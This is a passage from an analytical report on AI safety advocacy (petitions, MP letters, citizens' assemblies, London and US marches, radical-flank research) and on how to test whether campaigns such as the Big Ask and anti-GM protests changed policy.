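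Congressional staff say much the same. In a 2011 Congressional Management Foundation survey, they rated constituents' visits as most influential, followed by individual messages, lobbyists and form letters. Most said even form letters had some influence. Staff have a reason to say they listen to voters, but *Turning Out the Grassroots*, which draws on interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff, also found that calls and visits mattered more than email, which was modestly effective only under rare conditions.

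The content of constituents' emails can matter too. Policymakers tend to think that people who disagree with them know less about the subject. When Bergan and colleagues showed elected local officials an email about the minimum wage, the officials rated a writer who disagreed with them as understanding the issue better if the email cited a study. This gives campaigns a reason to ask supporters to write a paragraph of their own, though it doesn't show that citing research wins votes, because the writer was fictional and the officials only gave ratings.

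In a campaign to make AI companies liable for harm, PauseAI UK encouraged supporters to meet their MPs, using a policy briefing as background. One participant who had never contacted an MP before found the process "shockingly smooth". Ordinary constituents may find it harder to meet a member of Congress. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which Magee also describes, a campaign group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as campaign donors.

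A meeting doesn't guarantee influence either. In *Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) ran four experiments in two state legislatures and found that lobbyists' approaches had no significant effect on legislators' positions. A nonpartisan member of the legislature's own staff influenced them more than a passionate citizen or a professional lobbyist did. But the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, and lobbyists think their influence comes from long relationships.

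### Pledges, petitions and open letters

Elections give politicians a stronger reason to answer. Before the French municipal elections of March 2026, PauseAI France asked candidates to sign pledges on AI safety, and it says the campaign attracted national press coverage. Municipal elections were an unusual choice, since mayors have no power over frontier AI, but the choice may have been sensible in the longer term, because municipal councillors make up most of the body that elects French senators and some mayors later enter national politics. A pledge is only useful if someone checks whether the winner keeps it. Australians for AI Safety instead used an election scorecard to rate parties, which it can do whether or not they cooperate.

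Voters can make pledges too, but these don't easily turn into pressure on politicians. In Greenpeace's Climate Vote campaign in Britain, 2,500 trained volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors. According to lgonza and a co-author, the campaign collected 223,737 pledges from voters but produced only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges.

PauseAI France has also run the most developed version of the federation's campaign on AI and jobs. It published a survey that *Le Monde* reported on, placed an opinion piece in *Le Nouvel Obs*, collected more than 70 personal testimonies, brought in six partner organisations and held demonstrations in three cities. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, but PauseAI's account lists no replies or changes of position from them.

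Surveys suggest that people find messages about jobs compelling, but messages about personal threats can backfire when a campaign asks for action. Magee summarises experiments with 101,451 people in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline added a paragraph on how climate change would threaten either the recipient's health or the foods they could buy. Both versions moved opinion in the campaign's favour but lowered petition signatures, by 13% and 15%. Levine and Kline think that people who expect to lose something become less generous with their time and money. Nobody has run the same test with jobs and AI. PauseAI could do so cheaply by sending different emails to random halves of its list.

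PauseAI's German chapter sought prestigious signatories rather than a large number of them. It wrote a public statement calling on the government to support red lines, limits that AI developers must not cross, and 152 professors signed. *Die Zeit* covered the statement in a newsletter, and national radio mentioned it several times. In Tilly's terms, the professors show worthiness, because officials can't easily dismiss them as cranks. They are too few to form a significant voting bloc, however, and PauseAI again reports media coverage but no response from the government.

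The petition that WeMove Europe launched with PauseAI in August 2026 reaches a much larger audience, since WeMove says it has more than 700,000 supporters. It asks the European Commission, the European Parliament and EU member states to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before they build or release them. It also asks the EU to lead work on a global oversight committee and a temporary pause until countries have drafted a treaty. Other demands, such as developing AI for human flourishing instead of profit, are so broad that an official could agree to them without doing anything.

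No official has to answer this petition, because it is on the campaign's own website. The EU has a formal procedure, the European Citizens' Initiative, which obliges the Commission to respond if a million people sign. Even a huge official petition can fail. In 2019 a petition on the British parliament's website asking the government to cancel Brexit gained a record six million signatures, but Britain still left the EU.

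A petition can still help a campaign grow by collecting the email addresses of people who may do more later. Early signatures also attract others. Sociologists randomly varied the number of signatures shown on 400 Change.org petitions, between 5 and 59, and found that those that started with more went on to gain more, although the effect was modest. A successful campaign can be much larger. About 300 people per MP wrote letters for the Big Ask, the climate campaign, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch.

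### Citizens' assemblies and public debates

People who send emails, sign petitions or march have chosen to come forward. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead invite a large random group, then select from those who accept so that the members resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and agree on recommendations. An assembly takes far more effort than a poll, but its members have time to think before they answer.

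Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected citizens met over three weekends. They broadly accepted the technology and wanted Europe to regulate it and educate people about it rather than halt it. Their advice was not binding, and it came too late to shape the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023.

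France held public debates linked to an AI summit. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory body, describes one about work, in which participants warned that automated systems could make work less meaningful and less secure when employers introduced them without consulting staff. Speakers included trade unionists and a translators' group. A representative of the data protection authority pointed out that the law already protects workers. Ministers can learn from such a debate where existing rights aren't working, but not how many people share the speakers' concerns.

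PauseAI has also used the term "citizens' assembly" for a discussion at the end of its London march in February 2026. PauseAI says that people who came because they were concerned about AI's present harms moved of their own accord towards supporting a pause. But everyone there had just marched past the offices of AI companies, many with placards demanding a pause. A random sample of Londoners might have reached a different conclusion, so the discussion is not comparable evidence to an assembly whose members are chosen at random.

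A random sample is much better evidence of what the public wants. An assembly could let people question experts who disagree about whether safety standards would work, then test whether they still prefer standards to a ban on more powerful AI. The organisers would have to choose the experts fairly. If most members still preferred standards, PauseAI would find it hard to claim that an informed public supports a pause. If most changed their minds, ministers would have a reason to take the demand for a pause more seriously, though voters who had not attended might not change theirs.

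Campaigners provide better evidence than citizens' assemblies of who will act. An assembly member may support a pause and never think about it again, while a constituent who asks for a meeting will probably remember the answer at the next election. Politicians have good reason to care about both groups, but they risk mistaking the people who write to them for the whole electorate. Research by Broockman and Christopher Skovron, which Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite, found that American legislators systematically misjudge their constituents' opinions, and linked the errors to hearing more from supporters of one party. AI companies could also exploit this by asking their employees and users to write to politicians.

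Giving legislators better information can change how they vote. Washington Monthly describes an experiment in which Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. An AI safety organisation could do the same before a vote on an AI bill. An independent pollster would need to write the questions and offer respondents realistic alternatives, and the organisation would need to send legislators the results even where local voters opposed its campaign.

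## Marches, walkouts and disruptive protest

Emails and surveys reach politicians privately, but a march also reaches journalists and passers-by, many of whom have never thought about AI risk. Charles Tilly's four elements, which PauseAI applies to its email campaigns, fit crowds even better. Marchers show worthiness through sober behaviour and neat clothes, or by including clergy and parents with children, which makes them harder to dismiss as cranks. Shared banners and chants show unity, so a politician can see what would satisfy the crowd. Large numbers of marchers suggest large numbers of votes. People show commitment by turning out in the rain or risking arrest, and a politician may infer that they will still care on election day.

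Protest organisers may want to show commitment, draw large numbers and present a united message, but these aims can conflict. A hunger strike shows great commitment, but very few people will join one. An organiser who welcomes every complaint about AI may draw a large crowd of people who want different things.

PauseAI UK works hard to show its worthiness, using a measured tone and hopeful images. It thinks the press finds its marchers more interesting because many have never campaigned before. Some are also very committed. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who paused her degree to work on AI safety and volunteers with PauseAI.

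### From two people to about a thousand

PauseAI UK's first protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, names them as Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, now the group's director. In October 2023, PauseAI planned protests in seven places across six countries on one day, which *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised as a record. By early 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people.

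On 28 February 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google. PauseAI UK organised the march with several other groups, including Pull the Plug, which is new and focuses on AI's present harms. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, about 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) put the figure at more than 300. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) described "thousands", which no other count supports.

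On 21 November, PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000 but does not say who counted. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported "hundreds", first in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* and then in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Either way, it was probably PauseAI's biggest march, but it is unclear by how much.

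This matters because PauseAI UK has said that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in late February would have grown to about 710 by 21 November, 8.7 months later, which is between the two reported counts. Growth from 300 to 1,000 over the same period would mean doubling every five months. Other plausible counts give very different rates.

| Crowd in February | Crowd in November | Implied doubling time |
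|---|---|---|
| 150 (half of the joint march) | 1,000 | 3.2 months |
| 300 (peak) | 1,000 | 5.0 months |
| 500 (whole day) | 1,000 | 8.7 months |
| 300 (peak) | 600 (one reading of "hundreds") | 8.7 months |
| 300 (peak) | 400 (another reading) | 21 months |

The first row takes into account that PauseAI shared the February march with other groups. PauseAI says that it and Pull the Plug were equally represented, though Miller thinks 150 is a little low for his side because many people came for both groups. Another participant guessed that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI.

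Two data points are too few to establish an exponential curve. Miller has said that he did not intend seven months as a precise figure, only to show that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. He also says that turnout depends strongly on how much work goes into organising, and that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy. Some of the growth may therefore reflect a larger and more experienced team rather than greater public concern.

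PauseAI UK hopes to organise a march of a million people after an AI disaster that falls short of extinction. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the claimed rate, so the plan depends on the disaster. One sympathetic critic put the chance of the scenario at 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government then agrees to negotiate a pause. Miller put the chance of the disaster at 30% and objected that the last two steps are closely linked, since a government would be much more likely to act after a disaster. If so, the critic's figure is too low, but nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers.

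The events of September 2026 were a small test of whether alarming news brings large numbers of people out to protest. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused his former employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days, and the group protested at the gates of Downing Street a week after Coxon's warning. Yet about 1,000 people at most marched in November, which would be no more than one in twenty of the new sign-ups even if all the marchers had joined in September. Many of those who didn't march presumably live far from London, but the gap resembles the one between people who say they will sign a petition and people who do.

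### Marches and a walkout in the United States

American protests have been spread over more places, and at least some have drawn small crowds. On 11 July 2026, the group Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. It wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. The writer Sloan (2026) praised the elegance of this demand in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, but would not have joined a march against AI in general.

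A conditional promise is easier for a company to make than an immediate pause, because it requires no action until rivals agree. Every company could therefore make the promise and carry on as before. The London marchers in February also asked company heads to back a pause in principle. PauseAI says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has already done so, though one marcher remembered his words as "I think so" and wanted a firmer commitment.

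The most widespread American action was a walkout on Tuesday 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, organised by Irreplaceable, a non-profit that had launched only in August. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If that were typical, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationally, roughly as many as the highest estimate for PauseAI's London march. Turnout may have been much higher in other cities, but the number of locations is weak evidence of how many people took part.

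A walkout could in theory show more commitment than a weekend march, because people who leave work may lose pay or annoy their employers. To judge this, a politician would need to know how many protesters had walked out of a job or a class.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* compares the action to the rally of 12 June 1982, when a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. It claims that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The two governments never agreed to the freeze. They signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range nuclear missiles five years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The freeze campaign may have helped, but the rally's size doesn't show that it did.

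### One crowd, several demands

Pull the Plug began in late 2025. According to Transformer, its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start Extinction Rebellion. The group says on its website that it is not against technology or AI. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. This is a demand about how to decide AI policy, and an assembly might well reject the pause that PauseAI wants.

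Speakers and marchers at the February march had still other aims. Transformer reported that the marchers included picture-book illustrators who feared AI would replace them, and many people worried about data centres and water. One speaker, who had won a legal case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

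At the discussion afterwards, participants sat at about a dozen tables and then summarised their conversations for the room. One table reported that everyone could agree on letting people hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary mentioned extinction first, but as one item in a long list. A chant telling "techbros" to go back to the basement led to a long argument within PauseAI UK about whether the word "techbros" helped the cause. The wording matters because PauseAI wants to recruit people who work in technology and to appeal to voters of every party.

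By the end of the year, the two groups were marching separately, two weeks apart on the same route. On PauseAI's march of 21 November, marchers spoke to Anadolu about extinction and loss of control, and one wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems. On 5 December, hundreds followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to Downing Street. Mills names Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as joint organisers of that march, while Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) names only Pull the Plug.

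Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre planned near Great Torrington. Other speakers objected to a data centre in Brick Lane, in east London, and a student spoke about graduating into unemployment. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage among its reasons for marching, but doesn't mention extinction.

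The division is less clear at other events. In September, a Pull the Plug activist stood up during a panel in London and stopped it. According to Anadolu's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*, she spoke of people's fear on hearing of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, and then of data centres causing drought. Irreplaceable combines the same subjects in its appeal, promising to defend people's careers, backyards, privacy and lives, and quoting people at AI companies on the risk of extinction. A sign at its San Francisco rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

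Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, thinks diverse groups can work together if they share an overall goal. Climate campaigners disagree about much, she told Transformer, but all want to limit warming. She is unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on something similar, but suggests that the groups meet regularly and try. Social Change Lab has looked for an issue that might unite them, and found that autonomous weapons were the most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In its British trial of messages, environmental harm was best at making people willing to act, so the issue that most makes people see AI as a threat may not be the one most likely to get them to protest.

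The demand to "slow down" is broad enough to unite most of these marchers, but politicians can respond to it in different ways. A minister could please the people from Devon by rejecting a planning application for a data centre, without affecting the development of frontier AI. An American freeze would do more for PauseAI's cause, provided the law covered training new models and not just constructing buildings. PauseAI gains numbers by marching with others, but loses some control over what politicians think the crowd wants.

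### Hunger strikes, blockades and a threat

Some activists think one-day marches are too easy to ignore. In 2025, a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, a documentary maker, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that putting pressure on a company means coming every day and "actually being annoying".

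Climate activists in several countries have used hunger strikes to press governments, but the AI strikers targeted companies. Unlike elected governments, companies don't need votes, but strikers may still be able to put pressure on them through their staff, who may dislike passing a hunger striker on the way to work. Trazzi saw the attention the strikes received in the press and online as evidence that the public already agreed with him, but people can follow a hunger strike with interest and still oppose its demands.

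The American group Stop AI has used civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. PauseAI and several other groups forbid their members to do anything illegal. Supporters of civil disobedience argue that the suffragettes and the civil rights movement used arrests to win attention, and that being arrested shows a level of commitment that a petition cannot.

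In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist purportedly made a threat. Transformer reported, while details were still emerging, that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning all violence. Most AI activists reject violence, but a group can't fully control what individuals do in the name of its cause, and control gets harder as a movement grows. The later London marches seem to have been peaceful. Mills reports that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon at the 5 December march.

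### The radical flank effect

Political scientists and sociologists call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. The radical flank effect is the influence, positive or negative, of this part on support for the movement's moderate groups. Radicals may draw attention to an issue and make moderate groups look reasonable. They may also make the public associate the whole movement with behaviour people dislike, which is what Anton Leicht fears from "crackpot protesters".

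*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the second group was. Participants supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, although its description had not changed, and participants identified with it more.

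In the experiments, the effect came from radical tactics, not a radical agenda. This suggests that a demand to ban superintelligence will not, on its own, make safety standards look moderate. PauseAI has an ambitious agenda but law-abiding tactics, so on this evidence its protests should do little to help Australians for AI Safety or other groups with milder demands. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics tested, and PauseAI might be among the groups that benefit from them.

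However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that people supported movements less when activists blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of their six experiments, people also became less supportive of the cause. The two papers are compatible, since a blockade can harm the group that carries it out and help a more moderate one. But the moderate group gains little from looking better than the radicals if the public also becomes less supportive of their shared cause.

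Studies of real protests have also found a positive effect. Social Change Lab surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. The survey had no control group, so other events that month could explain part of the change. Rogers also cites Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the issue's profile, after which moderate groups won policy changes. An energy crisis was also pushing up heating bills at the time, which would have made insulation more attractive to ministers anyway.

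None of this makes a case for violence. Participants who read about an attack in an online study are in no danger, and they don't see how police or a government would respond. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s, found that non-violent protests raised the Democratic vote among white people living nearby, while violent ones lowered it. Rogers warns that violence can taint an entire movement.

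AI safety also differs from the causes in these studies. Most people already had a view on climate change and could tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil. Far fewer know the difference between PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, whose names sound alike. A moderate group can benefit from the contrast with a radical one only if people see the two as separate. If someone first hears about AI safety through a blockade or a threat, that may shape their view of all the groups.

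### Do small protests help?

Leicht's objection applies to protests that are small or odd as well as those that break the law. One critic of PauseAI US's strategy argues that passers-by instinctively distrust an angry crowd with an unfamiliar cause, and that they learn little from a protest about the reasons behind it. AI companies could also encourage the press to link the protesters with vandals or anti-technology terrorism. The critic thinks campaigners should explain the danger to the public in other ways before asking people to march.

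Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, calls the fear of a backlash baseless. She thinks small protests are the only way to get large ones, because they teach people how to organise and make AI danger an acceptable subject of conversation. She accepts that nobody has proved by experiment what makes movements succeed, but is confident from studying their history. A critic would like her to poll bystanders. This seems fair, since a poll would be fairly cheap and neither side has much evidence about how the public sees these protests.

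The record so far doesn't settle the argument. London's crowds grew from two people to several hundred in about three years, as we would expect if Elmore is right. But she has said her own group's San Francisco protests stayed at about 25 to 40 people while it added other locations, and Irreplaceable's rally there in October 2026 was no larger. Elmore said on a podcast that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Many people in San Francisco understand AI, so protests there may have to attract people from outside that group.

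Other critics point out that many large protests did not follow a long series of small ones. Examples include the campaign against SOPA, an American bill on internet piracy, and the protests over a new railway station in Stuttgart. Defenders of small protests reply that these campaigns drew on years of earlier organising, in Stuttgart's case by German environmentalists. A more plausible version of Elmore's argument is that an existing movement can respond when something shocking happens. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany had mass protests, while many countries with weaker environmental movements had very few.

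PauseAI UK's protest at Downing Street, one week after Coxon's warning, fits this argument. The group already had organisers and a mailing list, so it could give alarmed people a protest to join. Irreplaceable's walkout also fits, but it shows that organisers need not come from earlier AI protests. Irreplaceable reached 50 cities and campuses within about three months of launching because its founders already knew how to organise and 18 partner groups helped.

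Those partners include the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the trade union National Nurses United. They can reach far more people than PauseAI, but most Americans would place them on the left. Liberals have grown more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives' worry has hardly changed, and marches led by these groups could widen that gap. Felix de Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, told Transformer that the group wants to remain bipartisan "at all costs". It may have to accept smaller crowds to do so.

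## How to tell whether a campaign changed policy

A campaign can influence policy at five levels. It has access when officials or legislators hear its case. It influences the agenda when they take up a subject they would otherwise have left alone, for instance in a debate or committee hearing. It influences wording when its ideas or sentences appear in a bill. It influences adoption when a rule passes that would have failed without it. It influences enforcement when officials apply the rule years later and companies change what they do.

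Evidence for one level says little about the others, so a record of meetings with ministers shows access and nothing more.

### Four tests

When a government does what a campaign demanded, the campaign may have caused the decision, or ministers may already have planned it. Campaigners may have picked the demand because it looked winnable, or the same news may have alarmed both campaigners and ministers. A group that makes twenty demands will probably see a few of them met even if its campaigning has no effect.

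Researchers use several tests to judge whether a campaign changed policy. The simplest is timing, since a campaign can't have caused a decision that came before it. But campaigns grow when their subject is already in the news, so a policy that follows a campaign may be a response to the news instead.

Documents are usually better evidence. A researcher can follow a proposal through drafts, letters and minutes to see who wrote it first. Unusual details are the most useful, because many people call for "independent testing" of AI, but few would choose the same odd definition or number on their own.

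Comparing places helps researchers estimate what would have happened without the campaign. If similar countries without a campaign adopted the same policy at the same time, the campaign probably made little difference. Researchers also list rival explanations and work out what should have happened if each were true. For example, if a change of government explains the policy, the policy should have moved after the election, however many people marched before it.

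### What political scientists have found

In 2002 the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed a decade of journal articles and found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations affected policy no more than half the time. Burstein's *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (2019) examined tests of nineteen theories of advocacy published in 25 journals between 2000 and 2018. The theories' predictions fitted the data just over half the time.

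These figures don't mean that a new campaign has an even chance of success, because they come from published tests, and researchers tend to study prominent issues that had already made some progress. Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* avoids this problem by using a random sample of policy proposals. He found that public opinion can prevail, but chiefly on the few issues that people notice. Most issues drew so little political activity of any kind that it hardly mattered. This supports campaigners who try to get more people to notice AI as an issue, since most people already agree with them that it needs regulation.

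By contrast, a much more famous 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, recounted in a critique by Bashir (2015), concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence on American policy, while average citizens and mass-based groups had little or none. Gilens had collected survey data on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002, estimated support for each among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the policy took effect within four years. He and Page then added the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. If their conclusion is right, PauseAI's plan to build a mass movement seems to have very little chance of working.

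Critics doubt that the data can support this conclusion. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people were almost identical (a correlation of 0.94), so Gilens also looked separately at proposals on which income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) shows that this step created a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups of data disappears when the groups are combined. Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, but by definition had relatively low support among the poor. Proposals that the poor liked more were less likely to pass, but had relatively high support among the poor. Within each set, proposals with more support from the poor were more likely to be adopted, but this relationship disappeared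 when Gilens combined the sets.

Enns thinks these data can't separate the influence of income groups, so he analysed the public as a whole. He estimates that the odds of adoption were about 22 times higher at the highest level of public support than at the lowest, compared with 11 times for support from business groups and 3 times for support from mass-based groups. The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. These are associations, and officials may sometimes persuade the public instead of following it. Enns also says he cannot know whether his model is the true one.

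The dispute was also about what counts as influence. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, pointed out that if middle-income people had been as successful as the affluent on the disputed proposals, only about 20 outcomes would have changed in more than two decades. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, objected to relying on agreement between the two groups. People who get what they want because richer people want it too have not shown that they have any power. Likewise, a campaign that gets what a minister already wanted has not shown that it changed policy.

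Neither side could measure the influence of the very rich, because the 90th percentile of household income was only about $155,000 in 2022. This is a serious gap for AI policy, given the wealth of the donors behind Leading the Future.

### The Big Ask

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is one of the best-documented campaign successes. Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* traces it to a stairwell conversation in late 2004 between Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, who worked for the environmental group. Worthington wanted legally binding carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over several years, because a government could hit a target for a single year and then let emissions rise again. Early in 2005 Williams wrote a two-page draft bill that required cuts every year, annual reports to Parliament, and financial penalties for ministers who repeatedly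 failed.

Friends of the Earth then asked voters to send postcards to their MPs. About 200 postcards seemed to be enough to get an MP to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law, and 412 of the 646 MPs eventually signed. The government announced a bill in November 2006, and two years later only three MPs voted against it. (Others put the number at five.)

The order of events suggests that signatures alone did not persuade the government. By 1 September 2006, 380 MPs (59% of the Commons) had signed, but ministers had not agreed to a law. That day the Conservative leader, David Cameron, appeared with Friends of the Earth to call for one. Within six weeks the environment secretary, David Miliband, promised legislation, having said privately that Labour could not be the only party against the idea. Competition between the parties seems to have been decisive at the end, but Friends of the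 Earth deserves some credit for that too, because it had lobbied people close to Cameron.

The documents are stronger evidence that the campaign influenced the Act's wording. The Act's five-year carbon budgets match Worthington's original idea, and Miliband recruited Worthington to help draft the bill. But Friends of the Earth failed to get annual targets, which it had come to regard as essential and which Miliband called "silly". The independent climate committee appeared in a model bill that Cameron published, not in the group's own draft.

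Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, list several rival explanations: worsening scientific forecasts, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the Stern report on the economics of climate change, and business leaders who dropped their opposition. Tony Blair had begun planning to make climate change a theme of Britain's G8 presidency before Friends of the Earth took up the cause. In December 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, urged environmental groups to mobilise the public so that the government could justify stronger action, which means ministers had asked for some of the pressure they later gave in to.

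Both accounts say that Friends of the Earth was crucial, but each has a co-author who took part. Mike Childs helped to run the campaign, and Michael Jacobs advised Brown. The account Jacobs wrote with Carter gives ministers more of the credit. The Institute for Government's *Policy making*, which draws on a reunion of people involved, attributes the Act to both the campaign and Cameron's attempt to reposition his party.

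Comparisons with other campaigns also suggest that timing matters. Friends of the Earth had used much the same methods in campaigns on home energy and road traffic, with far less success. From 2008 its sister groups in seven European countries campaigned for their own climate laws, just as the financial crisis made climate a lower political priority. In Hungary more than 400 civil-society groups and a parliamentary committee supported a draft bill, but the government withdrew it before the 2010 election. The European groups were also smaller, and party-list elections gave them fewer individual MPs to target, so the crisis was not the only difference. A campaigner in Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Reflections on a European trip* concluded that catching the public mood at the right time may have mattered most.

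There is fairly strong evidence that Friends of the Earth influenced the kind of climate law Britain passed, but weaker evidence that Britain strengthened its climate policy because of the campaign. All the main parties were competing to look green, so some new policy was likely anyway. Without Friends of the Earth, it might well have been another non-binding programme.

Enforcement has been less impressive. Friends of the Earth campaigned to include aviation and shipping, which Carter and Childs count as a win. But *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024) reports that the targets had so far covered only emissions within Britain's borders, with international flights and shipping due to be added from 2033. The Grantham Research Institute's *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018) called for new safeguards to hold the government to account, such as a legal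 deadline for publishing its carbon plans. The Act may not last. BusinessGreen's *The Climate Change Act* reported on 27 November 2026 that Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, had told all the party's prospective MPs to commit to repealing it.

Whether the Act cut emissions is a separate question from whether the campaign caused the Act. British emissions fell by 46% between 1990 and 2022, but they were already falling in the 1990s, when power companies switched from coal to gas. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) used Germany to estimate what would have happened without the Act, and found that it had played a significant role in cutting emissions.

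Like the Big Ask, ControlAI's campaign seeks a single law with few precedents, recruits MPs from every party and has written a draft bill. But Friends of the Earth had the support of a majority of MPs, while ControlAI had about 7% in May 2026. The Big Ask also avoided taking a position on nuclear power so as not to lose supporters. The Climate Change Act imposed no immediate costs on anyone, whereas a ban on superintelligence would quickly restrict some of the world's richest companies, most of which do their most advanced work outside Britain.

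### Genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops faced powerful companies too. Activist groups began questioning the technology in the 1980s, when most people had never heard of it. They achieved little until 1996, when GM crops arrived in Europe. By 1999 public opposition had risen from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

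Several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. All the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and spring 1999. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began a de facto moratorium across the EU. The effects were still visible in 2018, when European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops and American farmers grew more than 70 million.

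We can't tell from the timing how much of this the protesters caused, because too much happened at once. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither event involved GM food, but both made people trust scientists and regulators less. Newspapers also became more hostile.

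Opposition rose by 18 points in Britain, 19 in France and 30 in Greece, although Britain had by far the worst outbreak of mad cow disease. If the disease had been the main cause, opposition should have risen most in Britain. This is a crude test, since the scare affected beef sales across Europe, but it counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

Another comparison is with the United States, where the same companies sold similar seeds and met no moratorium. But American farmers and consumers differed from Europeans in other ways, and the two political systems differed even more. European governments could block a crop nationally or delay its approval for the whole EU, and protesters had allies in several of these governments, including Green parties. Activists therefore had many places to win and needed only a few victories. Their protests could be tiny. In one, a handful of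 people dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters.

| Level | The Big Ask | Protests against GM crops |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Meetings with Brown and with people close to Cameron | Allies in several national governments |
| Agenda | Strong evidence: a majority of MPs signed before the government moved | Likely, but hard to separate from food scares and press coverage |
| Wording | Carbon budgets won, annual targets lost | Little evidence, as each country wrote its own measures |
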